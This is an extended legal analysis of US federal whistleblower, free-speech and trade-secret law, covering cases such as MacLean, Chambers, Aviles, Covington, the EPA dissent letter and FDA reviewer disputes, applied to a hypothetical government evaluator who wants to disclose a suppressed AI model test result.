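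The Department of Commerce replaced its scientific integrity policy on 19 August 2026 and left the 2008 speech order in place. The new order, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), has no section on public speech, but its definition of falsification includes changing or omitting results so that the record is inaccurate. Version (d) fits that definition if someone lowered the figure without a scientific reason. Unless NIST has its own procedure, an evaluator could send a written allegation to the department's scientific integrity officer. The time limits for the initial review, investigation, report and decision add up to 171 days, so the model would probably be on sale long before the process ended.

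### Why a good claim may bring little

Ceballos could sue because an 1871 statute lets people seek damages from state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. Congress has passed no equivalent for federal officials. In *Bush v. Lucas* (1983), a NASA engineer sought damages from the director who had demoted him after he criticised his research centre to the press. A civil service board had already restored his position and lost pay. The Supreme Court assumed that this had not fully compensated him but still refused to allow the suit, because Congress had created an elaborate system for such disputes. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Court ruled out damages suits against individual federal officers for First Amendment retaliation unless Congress authorises them.

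That system also determines where an employee can challenge a dismissal. Staff with full civil service protection can appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), an executive agency, and then to one federal appeals court. The board can order reinstatement, back pay and legal fees. In *Elgin v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Supreme Court held that covered employees must use this route even when they argue that a federal statute is unconstitutional.

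A lawsuit by immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, has made it harder to challenge speech rules in advance. Their association sued over a policy that bars them from speaking publicly without approval. An appeals court questioned whether such cases should still go through the civil service system after President Trump fired key officials there. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2026 in *Margolin v. National Association of Immigration Judges* (2026), which probably ended the judges' attempt to challenge the policy in court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Side With Trump in Immigration Judges Venue Fight* (2026). The appeals court then dismissed the case without considering the free-speech claims, as the judges' lawyers reported in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Fourth Circuit Dismisses Challenge to Government Policy Silencing Immigration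 Judges*. CAISSI staff who wanted to challenge a speaking ban under NTEU might therefore have to start with an administrative complaint.

Some federal employees can bypass the board because the administration dismissed them under Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, instead of under the civil service law. In April 2026, Judge Jesse Furman held in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* that a prosecutor dismissed this way could sue in an ordinary federal court, because Congress had not designed the board's process for such cases. In December, another judge allowed an immigration judge's challenge to an Article II firing to proceed, as Wagner reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026). An evaluator whom CAISSI dismissed for ordinary misconduct could not use this exception.

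### The EPA dissent letter

The clearest recent test of these protections came at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). On 30 June 2025, hundreds of current and former staff signed a letter accusing the Trump administration of damaging the agency's science and public health work. Many gave their job titles, but the letter stated that they were acting in a personal capacity. The next day, the agency's ethics director wrote that they were "simply exercising their first amendment rights", according to emails obtained by Bogardus (*Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no ‘concern’*, 2026). On 2 July, an agency lawyer advised against any personnel action, according to *Former EPA staff sue over First Amendment firings* (Kaeding, 2026). On 3 July, the EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, put about 140 signers on leave.

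The agency charged signers with "conduct unbecoming of a federal employee". By the union's count in March 2026, the agency had removed nine for misconduct, dismissed six probationary employees and suspended more than 50 for two weeks without pay. Democratic senators put the number of firings at 20 in a letter published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026). Other agencies reacted more mildly to similar letters. PEER's *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026) reports that NASA and the National Science Foundation punished nobody, and that the Federal Emergency Management Agency reinstated more than a dozen signers after eight months of paid leave.

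Zeldin said that the signers had used their official titles and that the letter was "riddled with misinformation". Kaeding noted that the agency did not specify the errors. In its termination notices, the agency added that the employees held public-facing jobs that required "alignment with the agency's communication strategies", according to Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025). In Lucas's *Deep State Strikes, as EPA Employees Who Signed Anti-Trump Letter Sue* (2026), Robert Moffit, a former federal personnel official, argued that staff who cannot carry out the president's agenda should resign. His argument is a good reason to discipline employees who refuse to do the work, but a weaker reason to punish them for signing a letter off duty, since Pickering sometimes protects public employees who criticise their employer. The internal legal advice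 should help the signers, but a lawyer interviewed by Bogardus cautioned that it does not guarantee a win, because they may have broken another agency rule.

Six of the dismissed employees with full protection appealed to the MSPB in December 2025, and their cases were still pending in May 2026. Two whistleblower groups have since taken on dozens of suspended signers. The board's ordinary appeals cover suspensions only if they last more than 14 days, so these signers, who were suspended for two weeks, would normally need another basis for appeal, such as a whistleblower claim.

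Seven probationary employees, who also could not use the ordinary appeal, sued at the end of June 2026, three in Washington and four in Illinois. The government can cite *United States v. Fausto* (1988), in which the Supreme Court treated an employee's exclusion from the appeal system as a reason to deny him another route to court. The plaintiffs can reply that applying *Fausto* to them would leave their constitutional claims without any proper hearing. The EPA also removed an outside adviser, who argues in *Betanzo v. EPA Complaint* (2026) that the agency's "zero tolerance" policy deters protected speech.

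As of early December 2026, more than 15 months after the first firings, neither the board nor the courts appear to have decided whether the punishments were lawful. The signers had criticised policies and disclosed no confidential test results, so an evaluator who published even version (a) could find it harder to show that the balance of interests favours them.

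## The MacLean case and unclassified findings

The EPA signers had criticised policy, but federal employees who disclose evidence of wrongdoing or danger can also rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which usually helps them more than the First Amendment does. The Act can protect both reports made as part of the job and leaks to journalists. How far it protects the disclosure of unclassified findings depends largely on the MacLean case, in which an air marshal told a reporter about a text message.

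### The cancelled missions

Robert MacLean was an air marshal for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), based in Las Vegas. In July 2003, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the government issued a confidential warning that al Qaeda was planning suicide hijackings, and the TSA briefed every air marshal in person. A few days later, the agency sent MacLean a text message cancelling all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. He thought this was dangerous. He also thought it was illegal, because a federal statute required marshals on high-risk flights and made long nonstop flights a priority.

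MacLean asked a supervisor about the cancellations and learned that the TSA wanted to save money on hotels. He then called the inspector general's office, where an agent told him nothing could be done. He told a reporter at MSNBC only after that call. Several members of Congress criticised the cancellations when the story came out, and the TSA put the marshals back on the flights within 24 hours.

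The TSA learned that MacLean had talked to MSNBC only after he appeared on television in disguise in 2004 to criticise the marshals' dress code. Colleagues recognised his voice, and he admitted the earlier disclosure during the investigation that followed. In April 2006 the TSA fired him for disclosing "sensitive security information", a category it had defined by regulation. Such information is not classified, and the TSA can share it with airport workers who have no security clearance. But the regulation forbade disclosing details of marshals' missions, and MacLean did not dispute in the Supreme Court that he had broken it.

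### Why a regulation was not "law"

The Act does not protect public disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law". It also excludes information that an executive order specifically requires officials to keep secret for national defence or foreign affairs. The Merit Systems Protection Board ruled against MacLean under the first exception. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews most of the board's decisions, reversed that ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the Federal Circuit 7–2 in January 2015.

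Chief Justice John Roberts relied mainly on the Act's wording. The Act protects employees who reveal a violation of "any law, rule, or regulation", but the exception in the same sentence mentions only "law". Congress had used the longer phrase nine times in that section, so Roberts inferred that it had left rules and regulations out of the exception on purpose. The exception for secrets requires an order from the president, and it would be strange if an agency could create the other exception by itself. Roberts added that if regulations counted as law, an agency could escape the Act by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing. Congress had passed the Act because it did not trust agencies to treat whistleblowers properly.

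The government's stronger argument was that Congress itself had prohibited MacLean's disclosure, because the Homeland Security Act of 2002 said that the TSA "shall prescribe regulations" against disclosures that it decided would harm transport security. Roberts replied that the statute authorized the TSA to prohibit disclosures, and that nothing was prohibited until an official used that power. The government's own position showed how much the official had to decide. It argued that the statute barred MacLean's disclosure, but conceded that a marshal could have revealed, without naming any flights, that important ones would go unguarded.

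Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissented only on this second argument. She thought the word "shall" made the prohibition Congress's own, and that Congress always has to leave some details to agencies. All nine justices agreed that a regulation alone is not "law", which is the point that matters most to an AI evaluator.

The Court also distinguished between statutes that prohibit disclosure and those that merely exempt information from release, as most freedom-of-information exemptions do. Only a prohibition triggers the exception. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, one of the statutes the government cited when it refused to release the AI testing framework, is stricter than most. It requires agencies to withhold certain information about cyber threats, but it would not cover a biological test result.

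The government warned that a ruling for MacLean would let each of the TSA's 60,000 employees decide whether to reveal security secrets, even though they rarely know everything behind a decision. Roberts called the concern legitimate but left it to Congress and the president to address. Congress could make the TSA's rules override the Act, or exempt the whole agency, as it has done for the FBI and the NSA. The president could prohibit the disclosure of sensitive security information by executive order, and the government suggested at the hearing that the order could copy the TSA's regulations. Roberts wrote that such an order would "undoubtedly" create an exception to the Act.

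The ruling came almost nine years after MacLean's dismissal. It rejected the board's ground for deciding against him, but the board still had to decide whether his disclosure met the Act's other requirements.

### What the Act requires

The Act covers employees of most executive agencies and applicants for jobs there. Its current text, in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, excludes some policy-making posts, the main intelligence agencies and the Government Accountability Office. The Act therefore covers most civil servants at CAISI, but probably not an evaluator on loan from the NSA. Contractors' employees must rely on other laws.

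The disclosure must concern one of five things: "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety"; abuse of authority; gross mismanagement; gross waste of public money; or a breach of a law, rule or regulation. Criticism of a lawful policy choice does not count unless the employee reasonably believes that it reveals one of the five.

The board treats a belief as reasonable if a disinterested observer, knowing the essential facts that the employee knew or could easily have found out, could reasonably reach the same conclusion. An employee can therefore be wrong and still have protection, but cannot ignore inconvenient facts. If the evaluator in the test case knew that the comparison had too few participants, or that a colleague had repeated it and found nothing, the observer would know that too. The managers' failure to give reasons helps the evaluator, because it leaves the observer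 with no explanation to weigh against the result.

The Act does not limit whom an employee may tell about unclassified information that no statute protects from disclosure. MacLean went to MSNBC without permission. He had complained internally first, but employees do not have to. The Act has separate, narrower routes for disclosing classified information.

A punished employee must also show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The agency can still win if it proves by "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have imposed the same punishment without the disclosure.

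### A substantial and specific danger

Teresa Chambers was chief of the United States Park Police, which patrols federal parks and some major roads around Washington. In November 2003 she told the *Washington Post* that her force was too small to protect the public properly. The Interior Department put her on leave and dismissed her in July 2004. The board at first rejected her whistleblower claim because reasonable people could disagree about how many officers the force needed. In 2008 the Federal Circuit held that the board had wrongly applied the test for claims of gross mismanagement, and that a warning about danger does not lose protection merely because it also concerns a disputed policy.

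In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit applied three factors for judging a danger: how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. Chambers had said that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that the Act protected this statement because she had named the place, the cause and a harm that was already happening. In the same interview, she had also said that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year. The court found that the Act did not protect that remark because the figure by itself did not show a danger. The board ordered her reinstatement in January 2011, more than six years after her dismissal.

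An evaluator who speaks to a reporter should expect the same sentence-by-sentence assessment. The law may protect disclosure of the finding about the model but not a remark about the agency's budget or its relations with the developer.

In the test case, the harm would be extremely serious and, with the release only weeks away, could begin soon. Likelihood, the third factor, is the evaluator's weak point, because someone would have to want to cause harm, get the model's help and then succeed in a laboratory. The Federal Circuit has said that the Act should not protect a warning about harm that could arise only under "speculative or improbable conditions", and the government would describe the test case that way. It could point to the Active Site trial, in which mid-2025 models gave novices no significant advantage in completing the core tasks. The evaluator would answer that the new finding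 is a measured effect in a different model, which a very large number of people will soon be able to use.

A disclosure should not lose protection merely because the harm depends on a criminal. In an older decision that the court cited with approval, a designer of body armour had warned the Army that real mines were far more powerful than those it had asked him to design for. The board held that the Act protected his complaint, even though the soldiers were in danger only if an enemy laid the mines. But a biological attack by a novice is not routine in the way that enemy mines are in war. A careful evaluator would therefore name the model, the task, the size of the effect and the release date, and avoid general warnings about catastrophe.

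### What Congress changed in 2012

The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 reversed several court decisions that had narrowed the original Act. In one of them, *Willis v. Department of Agriculture* (1998), the Federal Circuit had suggested that the Act did not protect what employees report as part of their normal duties. Under the 2012 amendments, a disclosure no longer loses protection for that reason alone. It also keeps its protection if the employee told only a supervisor, repeated something already public, spoke while off duty or had a selfish motive.

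The 2012 law, however, required employees who reported something in the normal course of their duties to prove that the agency acted in reprisal for the disclosure, which is more than other whistleblowers have to prove. In December 2017 Congress limited this extra burden to employees whose main job is to "regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing", and the board confirmed in *Salazar v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2022) that it applies only to them. An evaluator measures what products can do and does not normally investigate wrongdoing, so the ordinary rule probably applies. The written report in the test case can therefore qualify under the Act if its content does, even though it has no constitutional protection under Garcetti.

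Another part of the 2012 law covers censorship of "research, analysis, or technical information", defined as any effort to distort, misrepresent or suppress it. An employee may disclose evidence of such censorship only if they reasonably believe that it is causing or will cause one of the five listed harms.

This provision suits government scientists better than anything else in the Act, but an evaluator could fail to prove the causal link. CAISSI cannot block a release, so the agency would argue that publishing the result would not have made the model any less dangerous. The evaluator could reply that a public finding might have led the developer to delay the release or strengthen the safeguards, and that leaving customers with a false assurance is itself dangerous. The reply is reasonable, but it is much stronger if the evaluator knows that the developer fixed problems after previous tests.

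Under the 2012 law, an agency also may not apply a nondisclosure policy, form or agreement to its staff unless the document contains a set statement that it does not alter their existing rights. These include the rights to communicate with Congress and to report wrongdoing or danger to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates retaliation against federal employees. The current text of the Act also forbids any agreement that stops staff from taking such information to those bodies. An evaluator whose agreement lacks the statement may be able to challenge its enforcement, but the omission does not necessarily void the whole agreement.

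### When the danger comes from a company

MacLean and Chambers both accused their own agencies of making the public less safe. But the evaluator's finding is about a private company's product, and courts have been reluctant to apply a law about government wrongdoing to private wrongdoing.

Jorge Aviles audited ExxonMobil's international tax filings for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In February 2010, he told his supervisors that the company had committed more than $500 million of tax fraud. The IRS removed him later that year, citing 552 hours of absence without leave, among other reasons. In *Aviles v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2015), the Fifth Circuit held that the Act does not protect reports of purely private wrongdoing. The court feared that otherwise every disagreement between an investigator and a supervisor over how to treat a taxpayer or suspect could become a whistleblower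 case.

Aviles also alleged that IRS managers had covered up the fraud. The Fifth Circuit accepted that the Act may protect a report of government complicity, but it found his allegation too vague because he had not explained the "who, what, when, where, and how". The court contrasted his case with that of another IRS employee, Coons, who had described how officials manually processed a large fraudulent refund and shared confidential information with a taxpayer's lawyer.

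The Merit Systems Protection Board takes a somewhat more generous view. Cathy Covington was a forester at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the Interior Department agency that manages land held in trust for Native American tribes. She helped oversee a contract under which the Navajo Nation ran much of its own forestry. In December 2013, according to the board's decision in *Covington v. Dep't of the Interior* (2023), she found Arizona's transport department cutting trees beside a highway and sending them to the Navajo forestry department. She stopped the work, which she had no authority to do, and wrote to her superiors that the forestry department was breaking federal rules. The agency later decided that the contract did not cover that land.

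The board nevertheless held that the Act protected her December memos. It applied the rule, as summarised by the legal research service Midpage (2023), that a disclosure about wrongdoing by someone outside the federal government qualifies if it implicates the government's "interests" or "good name". Covington's agency reviewed and approved timber permits and managed the land in trust, so it had a clear stake in whether the Navajo department followed the rules. The board did not protect a later email about proposed harvesting, because she had no reasonable belief that a violation of environmental law was imminent.

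The Federal Circuit has not chosen between a test that requires government complicity in the wrongdoing and one that asks whether the wrongdoing implicates the government's good name. In *McCarthy v. Social Security Administration* (2025), a benefits employee had told her supervisors that a claimant might be committing fraud, and they told her to approve the claim. Her case failed under either test. On appeal she argued that the instruction was improper, but the court considered only what she had originally reported, the claimant's conduct. The decision does not bind later panels, but it is a useful warning to evaluators about how to word a report.

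A report that "this model helps novices with a dangerous task" resembles McCarthy's. A better report would add that the agency measured the effect, knew that it contradicted the developer's public statement, closed the file without giving reasons and let the public rely on a false assurance. It would then also cover the government's conduct, with the dates and names that Aviles left out. The report must be true, and the evaluator must make it before being punished, because a better explanation on appeal comes too late.

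CAISSI could still make a serious argument that its position differs from that of Covington's agency, which had legal duties over the timber. CAISSI tests models only by agreement and has no power to regulate the developer. If knowing about a danger were enough, every federal scientist who studied a private product could claim protection for any warning about it. But under an older board decision, which Midpage lists among Covington's key authorities, disclosures of outside wrongdoing may be covered where an agency oversees the outside body or "performs functions with" it. Joint testing under a formal agreement fits that description fairly well. CAISSI's reputation also depends on whether people can trust it to act on what it finds.

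An evaluator could also argue that the part of the list covering dangers to public health needs no government wrongdoing, because a private product can be such a danger, whereas only a public official can abuse public authority. None of these three cases settles that argument, since all three were about alleged violations of rules or law. However, the Act defines a reasonable belief by whether "the actions of the Government" are evidence of the danger, so an evaluator would be unwise to rely on the product's danger alone.

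### Versions (a) and (d), audience by audience

In their plain forms, version (a), the summary, and version (d), the two drafts, contain no classified information or company secrets of the kind that the main criminal statutes on disclosure cover, so the evaluator's chief risk is dismissal. The table assumes that the evaluator is an ordinary civil servant at CAISSI and that version (a) also describes how the managers closed the file.

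| Audience | (a) Summary of the result | (d) Evidence of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Senior manager | Probably protected | Strong protection |
| Inspector general | Strong protection | Strong protection |
| Congress | Probably protected | Strong protection |
| Another regulator | Uncertain, somewhat better than even | Probably protected |
| Press and public | Uncertain, somewhat better than even | Probably protected |

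The inspector general is the safest audience because a separate paragraph of the U.S. Code protects lawful disclosures to that office without requiring evidence of one of the five listed wrongs, so the evaluator would not have to solve the private-company problem first. The paragraph also covers disclosures to an agency's other units for internal investigation or review, which might include the Commerce Department's scientific integrity officer. The drawback, as MacLean's experience shows, is that the office can hear a disclosure and take no action.

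The Act gives disclosures to Congress extra support by providing that nothing in its list of prohibited practices authorises punishing an employee for giving information to Congress. But the whistleblower provision itself still requires the employee to reasonably believe that the information shows one of the listed wrongs, so version (a) is a little less secure with a senator's staff than with the inspector general.

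For the other regulator and the press, version (a) depends on whether the danger is specific enough and whether the government is sufficiently involved, both of which are contested. The Act does not exclude foreign recipients, so it could cover a warning to UK AISI or the EU's AI Office. However, MacLean and Chambers both spoke to American journalists, and an agency would probably argue that giving a finding to a foreign government is a different kind of disclosure.

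Version (d) avoids the private-company problem because the accused are federal officials. The board has read "rule" to include some internal agency policies, as in *Rusin v. Department of the Treasury* (2002), so falsifying a result in breach of the Commerce Department's scientific integrity order could well count as a violation. Lowering the figure to help a favoured company could also be an abuse of authority. The law on censorship of research expressly covers distortion, although the evaluator would still have to link the distortion to one of the listed wrongs.

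The drafts show what changed and roughly when, but they may not show who changed it or why. A manager might have found a real error in the analysis, so the evaluator should check for one before accusing anyone. A disinterested observer would take such an error into account if it was easy to find. But an evaluator who asks for an explanation and gets none does not have to prove a motive.

How an evaluator handles documents can matter as much as what they contain. Covington's agency removed her for mishandling records, including some with personal data that it said she had thrown into a public dumpster. Her protected memos did not automatically defeat that charge, and the board sent the case back to reconsider whether the agency would have removed her even without the memos. An evaluator who copies drafts to a personal account could face a similar charge from CAISI, so it is safer to tell the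 inspector general where the drafts are stored.

### The instruction and the executive order

The reported June 2026 instruction to stop publishing does not change these answers. If a formal regulation is not "law" under *MacLean*, an instruction from a White House official certainly is not. An agency may still control its own publications, so it could discipline an evaluator for posting an unfinished report under CAISI's name as though the agency had approved it. It would have a weaker case for punishing the same evaluator for telling a reporter about the danger.

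If managers turned the instruction into a written nondisclosure policy for staff, the policy would have to include the statement about existing rights. An oral instruction is harder to challenge for omitting that statement, because the Act refers to a "policy, form, or agreement". An evaluator who merely objected to the halt would be criticising a policy decision, and would need evidence that the halt had caused a particular danger or broken a particular rule.

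*MacLean* left the president free to create an exception by executive order. But Executive Order 14409 mentions nondisclosure only as a condition of the voluntary framework, and it does not identify any information that employees must keep secret. It leaves the agencies to decide which requirements are "appropriate", much as the 2002 statute left the TSA to decide what would harm transport security. Some of the listed protections are for intellectual property, which has little to do with national defence or foreign affairs. Agencies must also carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", which includes the Whistleblower Protection Act.

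The nondisclosure wording in Executive Order 14409 probably does not remove protection from version (a) or (d). The government could argue that presidents always delegate decisions about secrecy. Under the general order on classification, individual officials decide which documents to classify, and the Act still treats those documents as required by executive order to be kept secret. But that order sets out categories of information, criteria for classifying it and rules against disclosing it, while Executive Order 14409 has nothing comparable for test results. Its wording is even less likely to remove protection when the finding is biological, because Executive Order 14409 defines its covered models by their cyber abilities.

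A new presidential order could change that quickly. If it specifically required staff to keep unpublished test results secret for national defence, version (a) would probably lose its protection when the evaluator took it to the press or another regulator, even if nobody had classified it. The evaluator could still go to the inspector general or the Special Counsel, because the Act's provision for them has no exception for secrecy orders. The evaluator could also go to Congress, because the provision for Congress restricts only classified information.

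## FDA safety reviewers and company secrets

In version (b) of the test case, the evaluator's result comes with confidential material from the developer. Disclosing that material could be a crime as well as grounds for dismissal. The closest precedents come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where government scientists also judge private companies' products and often work from data the companies submitted in confidence.

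### David Graham and Vioxx

David Graham, a senior scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, began to worry about Merck's arthritis drug Vioxx in November 2000. A Merck trial had just found that patients on a high dose had five times the heart attack risk of patients on another painkiller, naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. Graham and the health care organisation Kaiser Permanente spent nearly three years comparing Vioxx with its main competitor, Celebrex. According to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*, they examined the records of 1.39 million patients, of whom 26,748 took Vioxx and 40,405 took Celebrex.

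On 18 November 2004, seven weeks after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Graham told the Senate Finance Committee what he and his colleagues had found. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004), he put the risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death at 3.7 times the Celebrex level for high-dose Vioxx and 1.5 times for low-dose. The study estimated that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra cases, a figure Graham considered extremely conservative. Using the higher risks from two of Merck's own trials, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000 cases in the United States and thought 30 to 40% of those people had probably died.

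Graham also said that his managers pressed him to change his conclusions that August, when he planned to present the study at a conference and advise against the high dose, and threatened to keep him from presenting. The director of the office that had approved Vioxx suggested changing the conclusions because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning. In September a manager called the study "a scientific rumor", and Merck withdrew the drug eight days later. At the time of the hearing, managers were still refusing to clear a paper that a journal had accepted. *The Lancet* published the study in early 2005.

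HealthDay's *FDA, Drug Industry Under Fire on Safety* (2004) reported that FDA officials defended their record at the hearing. Graham kept his job, but California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* relayed a *Washington Post* report that managers had made anonymous calls to a whistleblower group to discredit him.

Graham's testimony resembles version (a) more than version (b). The FDA had already posted the study report on its website, and his higher estimate came from Merck trials whose results were known. He could therefore say that a named product had caused tens of thousands of heart attacks without revealing anything Merck had a right to keep secret. But he was testifying to a Senate committee about a drug that was already off the market, and the evaluator in the test case may have neither advantage.

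Graham's complaint about standards of proof also applies to AI testing. He objected that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not, which could require impossibly large studies. He explained the statistics loosely, since a result that just misses the usual threshold does not mean there is a 90% chance of harm. But a small uplift study can easily miss a real effect, so a manager who closes a file over a statistically insignificant result has not shown that the model is safe.

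### The device reviewers

A second FDA case did involve company secrets. Scientists who reviewed medical devices wrote to Representative John Dingell on 14 October 2008, according to Canterbury, who testified about the case for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Medical Xpress (2010) reported that nine reviewers alleged that managers had overruled them without evidence and tried to intimidate them. In January 2009, a group of FDA scientists also wrote to President-elect Obama's transition team. They complained that managers had corrupted the review process, and cited software that helps doctors read mammograms.

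The legal trouble began with two *New York Times* reports, described in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014). The first, published on 13 January 2009, included possibly confidential details from a pending application by the software maker iCAD. The second, in March 2010, was about CT scans and drew on "scores of internal agency documents" about a GE Healthcare device for colon screening. It quoted one of the reviewers, whom the inspector general calls Scientist 1. GE's lawyers complained that the FDA had no right to reveal what the company's application contained, or even that it existed.

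The FDA received that complaint on 16 April 2010 and was monitoring Scientist 1's office computer by 22 April. An audit after an earlier leak had found that he alone had opened certain files without a valid reason. The monitoring software took screenshots every few seconds and recorded his keystrokes. The agency later extended the monitoring to four colleagues and ended it in October 2011. A notice at log-on had warned users that they had no right to privacy on the system.

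The software recorded everything, including the reviewers' emails to members of Congress. The inspector general found no evidence that the FDA had meant to capture those emails, and considered its worry about leaks reasonable. But the agency had not properly checked with its lawyers beforehand whether such intrusive monitoring complied with the Constitution and the whistleblower laws. Republicans on the House Oversight Committee objected that managers had recorded new messages when they said they were investigating a past leak. According to the Associated Press' *Republicans blast FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014), Democrats cited the inspector general's findings to defend the surveillance.

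FDA managers also wanted a criminal investigation. The inspector general's office turned down their first request in May 2010, saying it contained no evidence of a crime. The head of the device centre tried again with new material, but the department declined after consulting federal prosecutors, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. Senator Chuck Grassley called the managers' approach "management by investigation" (quoted in *The Washington Times*, 2014). The decision not to prosecute should reassure an evaluator only a little, because prosecutors drop cases for many reasons and no court ruled that the disclosures were lawful. According to statements that the *Washington Post* obtained and RAPS summarised, every staff scientist behind the letter lost a job, missed a promotion or was harassed.

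Later inquiries mostly went against the reviewers. The inspector general closed a case on their allegations in February 2010 after finding "no violation of law", then reopened it because the first inquiry had looked only for crimes. In October the office found "no evidence of retaliation", according to the Associated Press (2010). *US Special Counsel Finds FDA Whistleblower's Device Approval Concerns Unsubstantiated* (Brennan, 2015) reports that in a separate inquiry into approvals of colon-screening and mammography devices, the FDA's commissioner investigated and rejected the safety claims. The Special Counsel judged his findings reasonable, but she was assessing the agency's report on itself and did not repeat the science. The device centre did adopt a procedure for recording disagreements between its experts.

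Whistleblower protection depends on whether the reviewers' belief was reasonable at the time, so these findings do not show that the reviewers lacked it. But even a reasonable belief may not have protected them if the disclosure contained company secrets.

### The Trade Secrets Act

The main obstacle is section 1905 of the federal criminal code, usually called the Trade Secrets Act. According to the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, the Act applies to federal employees and a few other groups, including private-sector staff on loan to an agency under a particular exchange programme. It does not mention contractors' employees in general, so it probably does not cover a Los Alamos scientist, though the laboratory's secrecy terms would still apply.

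The Act forbids these people to disclose what they learn through their work about, among other things, any firm's "trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", unless the law authorises the disclosure. Under *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and "shall be removed from office or employment".

Read literally, the Act would make it a crime to mention almost anything about a company. In *United States v. Wallington* (1989), which concerned a customs officer who ran background checks for a friend, the Fifth Circuit limited it to information the employee knows is confidential because a law, regulation or official agency policy forbids its release. This helps an evaluator who discloses only public facts. Some risk remains even in version (a), since a prosecutor could argue that the agency's result concerns the developer's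 "processes" and that the reported halt on publication was an official policy. The evaluator's answer would be that the halt governed what CAISI published and did not make every fact about a model a company secret.

Safety information can be a company secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that health and safety data about pesticides could be a trade secret. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a developer's unpublished biology tests lose trade secret protection just because they reveal a danger.

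The exception for disclosures "authorized by law" can cover those authorized by regulation. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that a regulation could supply the authority if it affects people's rights, rests on power that Congress granted and went through the required procedure. A White House official's permission would not meet that test. The government's lawyers acknowledged in the MacLean case (Verrilli (2014), in *Reply Brief for Petitioner*) that *Chrysler* distinguished authority granted by Congress from the executive's inherent powers. The Court also held that companies cannot sue under the Act, so only a prosecutor can enforce it directly.

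### Does the Act remove whistleblower protection?

The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover public disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law", and *MacLean* limited "law" to statutes. The Trade Secrets Act is a statute, so the open question is whether its prohibition is specific enough.

The Merit Systems Protection Board decided in *Kent v. General Services Administration* (1993) that the Trade Secrets Act falls within the exception. The Federal Circuit endorsed that view in its 2013 ruling for MacLean, which the Supreme Court later affirmed. The opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Robert J. MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security*, called the Act "extremely detailed and comprehensive" and placed it "squarely" within the exception. The court was contrasting the Act with the vaguer aviation statute, so the remark was not necessary to the result and does not strictly bind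 later courts.

*Kent* also held that an agency's regulation could never be "law" for this purpose. The Merit Systems Protection Board retreated from that holding in *Robert J. MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security* (2009), and the Supreme Court in effect restored it in *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015). Neither decision changed what *Kent* said about the Trade Secrets Act. The Supreme Court's majority and dissent did not mention the Act, and the majority did not decide how specific a statute must be.

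An evaluator could still contest the point. The Federal Circuit took its test from a 1978 Senate report, which required a statute to leave no discretion, set "particular criteria for withholding" or refer to "particular types of matters". Congress used almost the same words in the freedom-of-information exemption for secrecy statutes. In *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987), the appeals court in Washington held that the Trade Secrets Act failed that version of the test because its long list covers practically every kind of business information. It is hard to see why a list too general for one law would be specific enough for the other. But the Board and the Federal Circuit hear most federal whistleblower cases, and both have taken the stricter view, so an evaluator would probably lose this argument.

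The Trade Secrets Act permits disclosures that the law authorises, so the evaluator could also argue, circularly, that the Whistleblower Protection Act authorises the disclosure. The agency would reply that the whistleblower law limits what managers may do to staff and does not authorise disclosures. If the evaluator were right, the Trade Secrets Act would never trigger the exception, contrary to *Kent*.

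The exception does not apply to reports to an inspector general or the Special Counsel. A court applied the same distinction to a man named Freeman, who had emailed classified information. The judges explained in their opinion, available on FindLaw, that disclosing such information is protected only when it goes to designated recipients like these.

### Research agreements and freedom of information

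Federal laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements. The statute that governs them, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, has two confidentiality rules, and the difference between them is important for an evaluator:

- **What the company supplied.** The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtained from the company. Congress wrote this prohibition itself and left officials no choice, so it probably removes whistleblower protection for a leak to the press.
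- **What the joint research produced.** The laboratory's director "may" protect results for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had they come from the company. Under the reasoning in *MacLean*, a restriction that exists only because an official chose it is not a prohibition by statute.

The second rule suggests that Congress did not consider a government test result the company's property merely because the company provided the item tested. That supports treating the evaluator's uplift figure as the agency's own information, although an official could still restrict it.

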